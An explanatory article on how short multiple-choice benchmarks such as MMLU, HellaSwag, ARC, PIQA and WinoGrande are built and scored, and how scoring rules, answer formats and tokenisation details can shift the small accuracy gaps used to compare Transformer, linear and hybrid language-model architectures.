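# Comparing Language-Model Architectures on Short Multiple-Choice Benchmarks

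## The benchmarks and what they are used to claim

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its architecture is the arrangement of operations that turns a piece of text into a prediction, as distinct from the network's size, training data and training settings. Researchers who propose a new architecture usually train one model with it and one with an established architecture, then compare the two on short multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and WinoGrande. The gap is often only one or two percentage points of accuracy. Whether such a small gap is evidence about the architectures depends on how the scores are produced.

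### From text to a score

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 30,000 to 130,000 entries. The network then assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, so an "8B" model has 8 billion.

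Next-token probabilities can also be multiplied to get the probability of a longer piece of text. If a phrase has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it, the phrase has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Its log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that probability, about −4.6, which software computes by adding the logarithms for the individual tokens. The closer the log-likelihood is to zero, the more likely the text. An evaluator can therefore test a model on a multiple-choice question without having it write anything. The software computes a log-likelihood for each option, or for each option's letter, and takes the highest as the model's answer. The exact rule varies between evaluations.

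Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation; developers add those abilities in later stages. Comparisons of architectures mostly use base models. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2025) explains in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, that a difference that appears after the later stages could come from their data and objectives rather than from the architecture, and that those stages also add noise. The study, which Allen-Zhu ran at Meta, covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each pretrained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

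At each step of pretraining, the network processes a batch of text and the optimiser slightly adjusts the parameters. The 8B Transformers in Allen-Zhu's study went through about 160,000 steps of roughly six million tokens each. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during pretraining, and published scores usually come from the last one.

Training starts from random parameter values and uses the training passages in a random order. The software generates these random choices from a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce two different models with the same architecture, data and settings. Measuring how far their scores differ requires repeated runs, which are expensive. A single 8B run on a trillion tokens took Allen-Zhu about 40,000 GPU-hours, which cost roughly 100,000 dollars. The study therefore kept one seed and used its repeat runs to test different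 learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

### Transformers, linear models and hybrids

The architectures in these comparisons differ mainly in how they use the text before the current token. The standard design is the Transformer, whose central operation is attention. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the earlier values. This keeps every earlier token separately available, but the model has to store a key and a value for each one and search them all, so the work per new token grows with the length of the text.

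Linear models replace the growing store with a memory of fixed size, which they update at each token and carry along the text. The cost per token then stays constant however long the text becomes. In gated linear attention (GLA) and in Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix *S*, and the layer reads it by multiplying it with the current query. The two designs differ in how they write the current key *k* and value *v* into it:

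$$\text{GLA:}\quad S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

$$\text{Gated DeltaNet:}\quad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

GLA multiplies the old memory by a decay factor α and adds the new key-value pair. Gated DeltaNet does the same decay, but then looks up what the memory returns for the new key and writes only the correction toward the new value, scaled by a factor β between 0 and 1. The network computes both α and β from the current token. Mamba2, another linear model that often appears in these comparisons, is a state-space model with a different update rule.

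In the 8B models in Allen-Zhu's study, each layer of a linear model stores about a million numbers (256 × 4,096), regardless of the text's length. Each attention layer of the Transformer stores 2,048 numbers per token, so it stores more than a linear model's layer once the text exceeds 512 tokens.

Hybrids combine full attention with linear layers. The models in *FG²-GDN* (2026), for example, repeat a pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. Other hybrids run attention and a linear branch side by side within a layer. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), attention appears to look up earlier text, while the linear layers help build the query that determines what it looks up. The choice of linear design matters in practice because some of the largest openly available hybrids, including Qwen3-Next and Falcon-H1, use Gated DeltaNet or Mamba2.

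### How the questions came about

Examiners wrote the questions in ARC and MMLU to test people. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of 7,787 science questions from real school exams for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, sorted them with two simple programs. One searched a large body of web text for sentences that matched the question and an option. The other measured how often words from the question occur near words from an option. Questions that both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge, and the rest became ARC-Easy. A question about what a barometer measures went into the easy set, because many web sentences state that it measures air pressure. A question in the challenge set asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it (luster, mass, weight or hardness). The answer is luster,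 but "mineral" appears more often near "hardness". The challenge questions are therefore not necessarily harder for pupils, and eighth-grade questions make up about 41% of both sets.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The wrong options come from the same material. One mathematics question is how many numbers the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contains, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on the test, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90%. Most of the models they tested, including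 versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters, scored close to chance.

Researchers built HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA to be easy for people and hard for models. A HellaSwag question gives the beginning of a short scene and four possible continuations. In one question, a woman is chasing a dog outdoors, trying to give it a bath, and the right continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. The scenes come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and the right continuation is the text that followed in the original.

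*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) uses wrong endings written by a language model. This method can fail, as happened with SWAG, their earlier test. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, picked the right ending in SWAG 74.8% of the time even when the researchers deleted the beginning of the scene, so the machine-written endings must have been recognisable on their own.

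The remedy was a procedure called adversarial filtering. The researchers generated a surplus of wrong endings with a better model, split the questions at random into two parts, and trained BERT on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replaced the wrong endings that BERT easily spotted with ones that fooled it. They repeated this with a new random split and a newly trained BERT each time until its accuracy stopped falling. Finally, crowd workers checked the results, and the researchers removed machine-written endings that people found realistic. Absurd endings remained, such as advice to a driver to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People answered more than 95% of the finished questions correctly, compared with 47.3% for the best model at the time.

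WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out whom or what a sentence refers to. For example, in "Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so _ had less time to get ready for school," the blank stands for Robert. If "less" becomes "more", it stands for Samuel. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write such sentences in pairs that share at least 70% of their words, so the wrong option is the other name. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 questions remained.

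A lighter form of adversarial filtering, AfLite, then removed questions with hidden giveaways. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and used the model to convert each remaining question into a list of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists and had each one predict the answers to questions outside its subset. A question became a candidate for removal if at least three quarters of its predictions were right. The procedure deleted the 500 most predictable candidates and repeated these steps until a round produced fewer than 500 candidates. Many of the deleted sentences shared a pattern of tone. In one, a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because it found them exciting, and the positive word "exciting" points to the balls. The filtering left 12,282 questions, and evaluators now score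 models on 1,267 of them.

PIQA's questions are about the physical world. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (*PIQA*, 2019) showed crowd workers do-it-yourself instructions from Instructables as inspiration and asked them to write a goal, a way to reach it, and a "trick", a similar solution that fails, often for a subtle reason. To make an outdoor pillow, one solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band; the trick replaces the bag with a tin can. In roughly 60% of questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. The researchers dropped questions on which other workers disagreed and then applied AfLite.

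The table gives the number of questions that evaluators now score on each benchmark, as listed in *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The MMLU figure is slightly below the 14,079 test questions that Hendrycks and colleagues counted. The figures for HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande are for their validation sets, which were originally meant for checking models during development. Evaluators use the validation set for WinoGrande because the answers to its test set are not public, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). The last column shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), which compares types of attention by their average score on these six tests.

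| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Questions scored | Human accuracy | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 14,042 | 34.5% (crowd workers), about 90% (experts, estimated) | 74.9% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 10,042 | 95.7% | 75.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | about 25% | 2,376 | – | 83.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | about 25% | 1,172 | – | 56.7% |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 1,838 | 94.9% | 76.6% |
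| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 1,267 | 94.0% | 68.4% |

The scores need to be read relative to chance. An ARC-Challenge score of 56.7% is about 32 points above guessing, while a higher PIQA score of 76.6% is only about 27 points above it.

### Why architecture researchers use them

Small base models can do little that researchers can measure besides answer multiple-choice questions. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such evaluations, that writing, mathematical reasoning and coding tasks give less useful signals early in training and for small models before instruction tuning. Multiple-choice questions are still useful because a model that cannot write a sensible paragraph about minerals may assign the correct answer, "luster", a higher probability than "mass".

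The multiple-choice format also removes the problem of judging free text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain the widely used evaluation software lm-eval, explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that the same correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent wordings are themselves language models. With a fixed list of options, software can check correctness mechanically. The method requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, but researchers who train their own models always have them.

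The tests are useful only for models within a certain range of capability. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) reports three small models that score 23% to 24% on MMLU and 25% to 27% on ARC-Challenge, about what guessing would produce, although the same models score well above chance on ARC-Easy. The tests have long been too easy for frontier models; *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) already reported a system scoring 91.2% on WinoGrande, against 94% for people. Base models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters fall in between. In Allen-Zhu's runs on a trillion tokens, a plain Transformer's MMLU score rose from 44.5% at 1.3B to 53.2% at 3B and 60.6% at 8B, so MMLU can measure differences in capability between models of this size.

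### The claim and the reasons to doubt it

The usual claim is that a new model beats the Transformer by, say, 0.8 points in mean accuracy over a suite of equally weighted tests. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) reports that some versions of its new linear model, at 374 million parameters, slightly surpass a Transformer on average. Other papers compare their model with an earlier linear model. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced Gated DeltaNet, reports an average of 55.32% for it against 54.89% for Mamba2. The successor paper, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), reports 53.11% for its own model against 52.07% for Gated DeltaNet. Because these two models have memories of the same size, it attributes the gain to a stronger rule for updating the memory.

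Similar claims appear in larger studies. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), from Nvidia, found that an 8B hybrid beat the matching Transformer on all 12 common language tasks it compared. Allen-Zhu writes that papers on linear models typically report matching or beating Transformers, and found the same pattern. At 8B and one learning rate, an improved Gated DeltaNet averaged 67.9% over 13 tests, compared with 67.1% for a Transformer. Both models had Canon layers, small additions that mix each token with the three before it.

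Two equally good architectures can score 0.8 points apart, partly because of how their performance is measured. Zellers, Sakaguchi, Bisk and their respective colleagues wrote their tests for models that had first trained on thousands of the questions, but a base model today sees few or no solved examples. Nobody settled in advance how to pose the questions under these conditions or how to turn probabilities into an answer, and both choices affect the score. Each test is also a limited sample, so a different set of 1,172 science questions would give a somewhat different result on ARC-Challenge.

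A model's accuracy depends partly on chance. In Part 4.1 of the same series, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that random initialisation and data shuffling can change accuracy by 2–4% for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic studies. This variation is several times the typical gap between architectures. The ranking can also depend on when the models are tested. In Nvidia's comparison, the hybrid trailed the Transformer on MMLU early in training but led at the end.

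Averaging does not remove these problems, and it makes the result depend on which tests are in the suite. Gated DeltaNet averages 55.32% in the 2024 paper and 52.07% in the 2026 one, largely because the later suite adds a test on which it scores 30.20%. The two models in a comparison may also differ in more than architecture. Researchers may have tuned their own design more carefully than the baseline, or given the two models different data, token budgets or sizes.

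Two architectures with near-equal scores can still differ in abilities that the tests barely measure. MMLU and ARC largely test knowledge that a model stored in its parameters during pretraining. None of the six tests requires finding a fact in a long passage, where a model with a fixed-size memory would be most likely to perform differently from one that keeps a full record of the text.

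## How a model's answer is scored

An evaluation harness is software that builds a prompt from each benchmark question, runs the model on it and computes the score. One example is lm-eval, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. Each multiple-choice question is scored 1 or 0, and a benchmark's accuracy is the share of questions scored 1. Several small decisions affect how a question is scored, and some change a model's accuracy by more than ten points.

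### One question in two formats

A benchmark is a table with one question per row. Each row of ARC holds the question, the options, their labels and the label of the correct option. The mineral question has four options, labelled A to D, and the correct label is A. The harness fills in a template from the row to make the prompt.

In letter format, the prompt lists the options and the harness scores the model on their letters. With the question slightly shortened, the prompt is:

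```
Question: Which property of a mineral can you determine by sight?
 A. luster
 B. mass
 C. weight
 D. hardness
Answer:
```

The harness computes the log-likelihood of four possible continuations of this text, each a space followed by a letter: " A", " B", " C" and " D".

In cloze format, the prompt leaves the options out:

```
Question: Which property of a mineral can you determine by sight?
Answer:
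```

The continuations are now " luster", " mass", " weight" and " hardness". The harness appends each one to the prompt separately and computes its log-likelihood.

Gu and colleagues trace the cloze format to OpenAI's 2020 evaluation of GPT-3, where the model scored much better with it than with the options listed in the prompt. A base model learns to continue text in pretraining, but it has to pick up the exam convention of answering with a letter along the way. Which format gives the higher score depends on the model and the test. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense in the cloze format, because the prompt doesn't show the other options.

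Templates differ between benchmarks too. In Gu and colleagues' OLMES standard, a PIQA prompt begins with "Goal:" instead of "Question:". A HellaSwag prompt in cloze format is just the beginning of the scene, with no labels, so the task is the same as in pretraining.

### From log-likelihoods to a 1 or a 0

Biderman and colleagues describe how lm-eval computes the log-likelihood of an option. The software joins the tokens of the prompt and the option, drops the last token, and runs the model once on the result. At every position, the model outputs its next-token probabilities. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the option has three, the input is 22 tokens long, and the last three outputs are predictions for the option's three tokens. The software looks up the probability that each of these outputs assigns to the token that is actually there, and adds the logarithms:

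$$\ln P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the prompt and *a* is the option, made up of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The option's last token is not part of the input because nothing after it needs predicting. In letter format, each letter is one token, so the software can read all four log-likelihoods from the last output of a single run. Cloze format can take one run per option.

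Suppose a model's log-likelihoods in cloze format are −4.1 for luster, −4.6 for mass, −5.0 for weight and −4.4 for hardness. The harness picks luster, which has the highest value, and records a 1 because it matches the correct label. The model gave luster a probability of only about 1.7%, and many words that are not among the options may have been more likely, but they don't affect the score.

An option that wins by a tiny margin counts as much as one that wins easily. Gu and colleagues point out that the batch size and the type of GPU slightly alter the arithmetic, which can change the answer when two options are almost tied.

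The last step is to average the ones and zeros, and there are two ways to do this for MMLU. Biderman and colleagues average over all questions, as the benchmark's own script does, while OLMES averages the accuracies of the 57 subjects, so that a small subject counts as much as a large one. In letter format, Meta's Llama 3 8B scores 65.4% by the first method and 66.6% by the second. Across the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested, the two methods differed by at most 1.6 points.

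### Four scoring rules for cloze format

The model's answer to the mineral question depends on how the harness treats option length. If it divides each log-likelihood by the option's number of letters, luster gets −4.1 / 6 = −0.68 and hardness gets −4.4 / 8 = −0.55. Hardness now has the highest value, so the model's score on the question changes from 1 to 0, although its output is the same.

Evaluators adjust for length because each additional token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one. Long options therefore tend to have lower log-likelihoods than short ones, whether or not they are right. Four rules are in use:

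$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Raw:}\quad & \ln P(a \mid q) \\
\text{Per token:}\quad & \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{number of tokens in } a} \\
\text{Per character:}\quad & \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{number of characters in } a} \\
\text{PMI:}\quad & \ln P(a \mid q) - \ln P(a \mid u)
\end{aligned}
$$

The last rule takes its name from pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more likely one thing becomes given another. The text *u* is a prompt without the question, usually just "Answer:". The rule subtracts the option's log-likelihood after *u* from its log-likelihood after the full prompt, which leaves the amount that the question adds.

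In this example, option X has 2 tokens, 11 characters and a log-likelihood of −6.0. Option Y has 5 tokens, 30 characters and a log-likelihood of −9.0. Without the question, the log-likelihoods are −9.0 for X and −10.5 for Y.

| Rule | Option X | Option Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −6.0 | −9.0 | X |
| Per token | −6.0 / 2 = −3.0 | −9.0 / 5 = −1.8 | Y |
| Per character | −6.0 / 11 = −0.55 | −9.0 / 30 = −0.30 | Y |
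| PMI | −6.0 − (−9.0) = 3.0 | −9.0 − (−10.5) = 1.5 | X |

X's raw probability is about 20 times Y's. Both length rules favor Y because its individual tokens are easier to predict. PMI scoring favors X again because the question makes X about 20 times as likely as it is without the question, but Y only about 4.5 times as likely.

The two length rules can also select different answers. If Y's five tokens were short fragments totaling 15 characters, its per-character score would be −0.60 and X would win, but Y would still win under per-token scoring.

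Leo Gao set out the four rules in *Multiple Choice Normalization in LM Evaluation* (2021), a note for EleutherAI. He notes that GPT-3's evaluation used per-token scoring for most tests but PMI scoring for ARC and two others, and that the only stated reason was that it improved performance. EleutherAI's harness does not report per-token scores because they depend on how a model's text is split into tokens. Two models that assign the same log-likelihood to every piece of text can therefore get different per-token scores.

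Gu and colleagues consider this objection irrelevant. The rule only has to rank the options of one question for one model, so the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, stays the same. They add that counting characters has its own odd effects. For example, "yes" and "no" are both single tokens, but per-character scoring favours "yes" because it has one more letter.

Evaluators still have to settle some details after choosing a scoring rule. When OLMES divides an option's log-likelihood by its length in characters, it counts the space before the option, which slightly favours short options. Suppose one option has 4 letters and a log-likelihood of −2.0, and another has 12 letters and a log-likelihood of −5.4. The longer option wins if the harness ignores the space (−0.45 against −0.50), but the shorter one wins if the harness counts it (−0.40 against −0.42). For PMI scoring, evaluators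 also have to choose the prompt without the question. According to Biderman and colleagues, it can be empty, a special start token, or a placeholder such as "Answer:".

### What "acc" and "acc_norm" mean

For a multiple-choice test, lm-eval can report two accuracies from the same run. EleutherAI's documentation defines "acc" as 1 if the option with the highest raw log-likelihood is the correct one and 0 otherwise. "Acc_norm" first divides each log-likelihood by the option's length in bytes, which for plain English text is its number of characters. PMI scoring, which lm-eval offers separately as "acc_mutual_info", needs an extra run of the model.

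In letter format, acc and acc_norm are the same because all the scored strings have the same length. In cloze format they can differ widely. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Falcon-7B scores 60.7% on HellaSwag with raw scoring and 79.0% with per-character normalization. If a paper reports a HellaSwag score without naming the metric, readers can't tell which one it used, and that choice can change the score by about 18 points.

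### WinoGrande: one ending, two prompts

WinoGrande needs a different procedure because the deciding word comes after the blank, such as "less" in the sentence about Robert and Samuel ("so _ had less time to get ready for school"). A language model that reads from left to right predicts the name before it reaches "less", so comparing the log-likelihoods of the two names at the blank would not test whether it understood the sentence.

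The harness fills in the blank with each name and scores the rest of the sentence. One prompt ends in "so Robert" and the other in "so Samuel", and the scored text after both is " had less time to get ready for school." If that text is more likely after "Robert", the harness takes Robert as the answer. The probability of the name is not part of the score, so favouring common names does not help a model.

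The scored text is the same for both options, so dividing by its length cannot change which option scores higher. OLMES therefore uses raw log-likelihoods for WinoGrande, and differences in scoring rules cannot explain differences between published results on this test.

### Which rule gives the highest scores

Gu and colleagues compared the four rules on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using cloze format with five worked examples in the prompt. They used a random sample of 1,000 questions from each test with more than 1,500, except MMLU, where they used every question. The table shows the average accuracy of the 15 models on five of the six main benchmarks.

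| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | Per character | PMI | Best rule for most models | Rule in OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% | 70.0% | Per character (13 of 15) | Per character |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 49.0% | PMI (10 of 15) | PMI |
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% | Per character (15 of 15) | Per character |
| MMLU | 39.5% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 42.2% | PMI (8 of 15) | Per character |
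| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% | Per token and per character (7 each) | Per character |

The length adjustment adds 17 points on average on HellaSwag because the endings are long. PMI scoring helps where correct answers contain unusual wording. Gu and colleagues give the example of "whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to produce than "bathtub" whatever the question is. PMI scoring corrects for this by subtracting the option's log-likelihood without the question. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it was the best method for every model and raised the average from 33.0% to 54.1%.

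On PIQA, the same correction lowers the average by about 13 points, probably because PIQA's trick answers are often implausible in themselves, so their probability without the question already helps to identify them. PMI scoring subtracts this useful information along with the bias.

Gu and colleagues chose each benchmark's scoring rule mostly by accuracy, but also considered computation. OLMES uses per-character scoring for MMLU, although PMI was best for eight models, because PMI needs an extra computation and improves accuracy by almost nothing. For the benchmarks outside the table, OLMES uses PMI for CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, per-character scoring for Social IQA, and raw scoring for BoolQ, whose options are "yes" and "no". On average, using the fixed rule instead of each model's best rule lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on any benchmark, and by 0.2 points or less on most. All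 15 models are Transformers, so the comparison does not show whether the same rules suit linear models equally well.

Scoring every model with the same rule makes the scores comparable, but which of two similar models comes out ahead can depend on the rule. On ARC-Challenge, MPT-7B beats OLMo-7B by 46.3% to 45.5% with per-character scoring, while OLMo-7B wins by 46.4% to 45.7% with PMI scoring. On HellaSwag, MPT-7B is 0.6 points ahead of Falcon-7B with per-character scoring and 1.9 points behind it with per-token scoring. In each pair, both models answered the same questions with the same prompts, and only the way the harness used the log-likelihoods changed. Gaps of this size are typical of architecture papers.

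Published scores are computed under different rules. Gu and colleagues report that Falcon-7B's score on ARC-Challenge in zero-shot cloze format is 42.4% in Meta's Llama 2 paper, which scores per character, and 47.5% in the OLMo paper, which uses PMI. If an architecture paper copies its baseline's score from an earlier publication, its comparison can easily include a difference like this one.

### Spaces and start tokens

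Most tokenizers treat "D" and " D", with a space before the letter, as different tokens. In Llama 3.1, their token IDs are 35 and 423. An evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" and score " D", or end it with "Answer: " and score "D". The complete text is the same either way, but the model assigns the answer a different probability.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models, and all of them scored higher on MMLU when the space was put together with the answer letter. The gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.47% to 63.93% in a zero-shot test. The largest gain on any benchmark was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag in letter format.

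This is probably because a tokenizer normally attaches the space in "Answer: D" to the letter, so " D" is the form that appears in ordinary text. With numbers as labels, the effect disappeared for Llama 3.1 8B. Its tokenizer always separates a space from a digit, so both versions of the prompt produce the same tokens.

The position of the space affects some models' scores more than others'. Mistral 7B gained only 0.11 points, so Llama 3.1 8B's lead over it grew from 1.30 points to 3.65. The top two models also changed places. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.31% to 81.93% when the space was in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.24% to 82.60% when the space was part of the answer.

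A reasonable argument for scoring "D" without the space is that it is the same token as the "D" at the start of a line in the list of options. Gu and colleagues instead add a space before each letter in the list, as in the mineral prompt above, so that " D" appears in both places. When *Mind the Gap* tested this layout on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring " D" still gave the better result, but its 63.25% was slightly below the 63.93% without the extra spaces. Matching the two tokens therefore seems to matter less than how the tokenizer normally treats the end of the prompt.

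In cloze format, the same problem affects every option. The harness tokenizes the prompt and the option separately and joins the results, which may differ from the tokens produced by tokenizing the complete text at once. Biderman and colleagues avoid most such cases in lm-eval by moving any space at the end of the prompt to the beginning of the option.

Some models, such as Google's Gemma, also need a special token at the start of every text. Their developers placed it at the beginning of documents during pretraining, so leaving it out makes the input unlike the training data and changes the model's probabilities and score without producing an error message. OLMES requires the token for models that need it. In May 2024, EleutherAI's developers proposed making lm-eval always add it for Gemma models run through vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently.

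### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

The best-known case of scoring details changing a ranking involves the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public list run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The leaderboard ranked these models using lm-eval. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the scores of eight models under three programs meant to measure MMLU: the original code by the benchmark's creators, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and the January 2023 version of lm-eval.

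The original code, HELM and lm-eval all gave the model five worked examples and listed the options in the prompt, but their wording differed slightly. The original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, which lm-eval left out. HELM and lm-eval put "Question:" before the question, and lm-eval also put "Choices:" before the options.

The important difference was what each program scored. One question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, and the correct answer is A.

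- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, "A" to "D", and ignored all other tokens.
- HELM had the model generate its answer and gave a point only if the text was the correct letter. If the most likely token was some other word, the model got nothing, even if "A" was the likeliest of the four letters.
- The lm-eval code computed the log-likelihood of each letter together with the full text of its option, such as "D. It reduced global use of the US dollar".

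| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower with lm-eval than with the original code, while Falcon-40B scored only 3 to 4 points lower. Falcon-40B therefore moved from third place to first, ahead of both LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B. Among the small models, LLaMA-7B beat Falcon-7B by 9.7 points with the original code but trailed it by 0.8 points with lm-eval. A team that had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it with lm-eval would have compared its result with the published score and concluded that its training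 had failed.

The original code and HELM give similar scores. HELM counts an answer as correct only if the right letter is more likely than every other token, while the original code compares it only with the other three letters. With identical prompts and tokens, HELM's score could therefore never be higher. Falcon-40B nevertheless scored 1.3 points higher under HELM, so the difference must come from something else, such as the word "Question:", HELM's extra space or the order of the worked examples.

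It is less clear why lm-eval's old rule penalised strong models. Once the model has the letter, it can copy the option's text from the prompt, so the text should add little to the score. Gu and colleagues make this point about formats that list the options and then score their full text. Yet the text did affect the results, perhaps because summing over many tokens makes length matter again. Biderman and colleagues describe the old rule slightly differently from Hugging Face, saying that it scored the option's text without the letter.

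Biderman and colleagues later tested that rule zero-shot on newer models and found the same pattern. Mistral-7B scored 48.3% with the option texts and 58.6% with the letters, Falcon-7B scored 29.1% and 25.4%, and Llama 2 7B scored 39.8% and 41.3%. Mistral-7B's lead over Llama 2 7B was therefore 8.5 points with the option texts and 17.3 points with the letters.

While Hugging Face was writing its article, a contributor replaced the old rule by rewriting lm-eval's MMLU code to follow the original implementation and match its scores, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. Versions 0.4.0 and later score the letters. More recent versions also let users switch between formats with a single setting, according to EleutherAI's *LM Evaluation Harness* documentation. To reproduce an MMLU score from lm-eval, a reader therefore needs the version number and task settings as well as the benchmark's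 name.

Mai and Liang explain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that HELM still has the model write the letter, because services such as Anthropic's for its Claude 3 models do not provide token probabilities. They compared their scores for 25 models with the developers' published scores and found differences of up to 5.0 points. Llama 3 8B scored 66.8%, compared with a published 66.6%, while Mistral 7B scored 56.6%, compared with 60.1%.

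OLMES, which compares the probabilities of the answer letters, scores Llama 3 8B at 66.6% and Mistral 7B at 64.0%. Llama 3 8B's lead is 2.6 points in OLMES, compared with 6.5 points in the developers' figures and 10.2 points in HELM.

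## How the prompt changes the result: answer format and worked examples

After choosing a scoring rule, an evaluator must still decide whether the prompt lists the answer options and how many solved questions it shows before the test question. Either decision can change a score by ten points or more. The size of the effect differs between models, so these decisions can also change which of two models scores higher.

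### The same questions in both formats

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families on eight benchmarks, once in letter format and once in cloze format. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no solved examples. The table shows the models' average accuracy on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
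| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The letter format raises accuracy by 36 points on ARC-Challenge and lowers it by 36 points on HellaSwag. In letter format, the models are only about nine points above guessing on HellaSwag, although they usually pick the right ending when the harness scores the endings as text.

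Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely each task resembles pretraining. Continuing a HellaSwag scene in cloze format is much like pretraining, but many ARC and MMLU questions ask which of the following is true, so they make sense only when the model can see the options.

An experiment in the same study complicates this explanation. The researchers labelled 200 questions per benchmark by hand, marking a question as cloze if an option would complete its text into a coherent statement and as letter if the reader has to compare the options. They then trained a classifier on these labels to pick a format for each question. This usually gave lower accuracy than using one format for the whole test, with drops of 17 points on OpenBookQA, 8 on MMLU and 6 on PIQA, averaged over the models. How a question looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to which format suits a model.

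A second classifier, trained on the formats in which the models had succeeded, raised scores by 6 to 7 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. This gain is probably overstated, because the classifier's input included the index of the correct answer. If a model tends to pick "A" in letter format, the classifier can send questions whose correct answer is A to that format.

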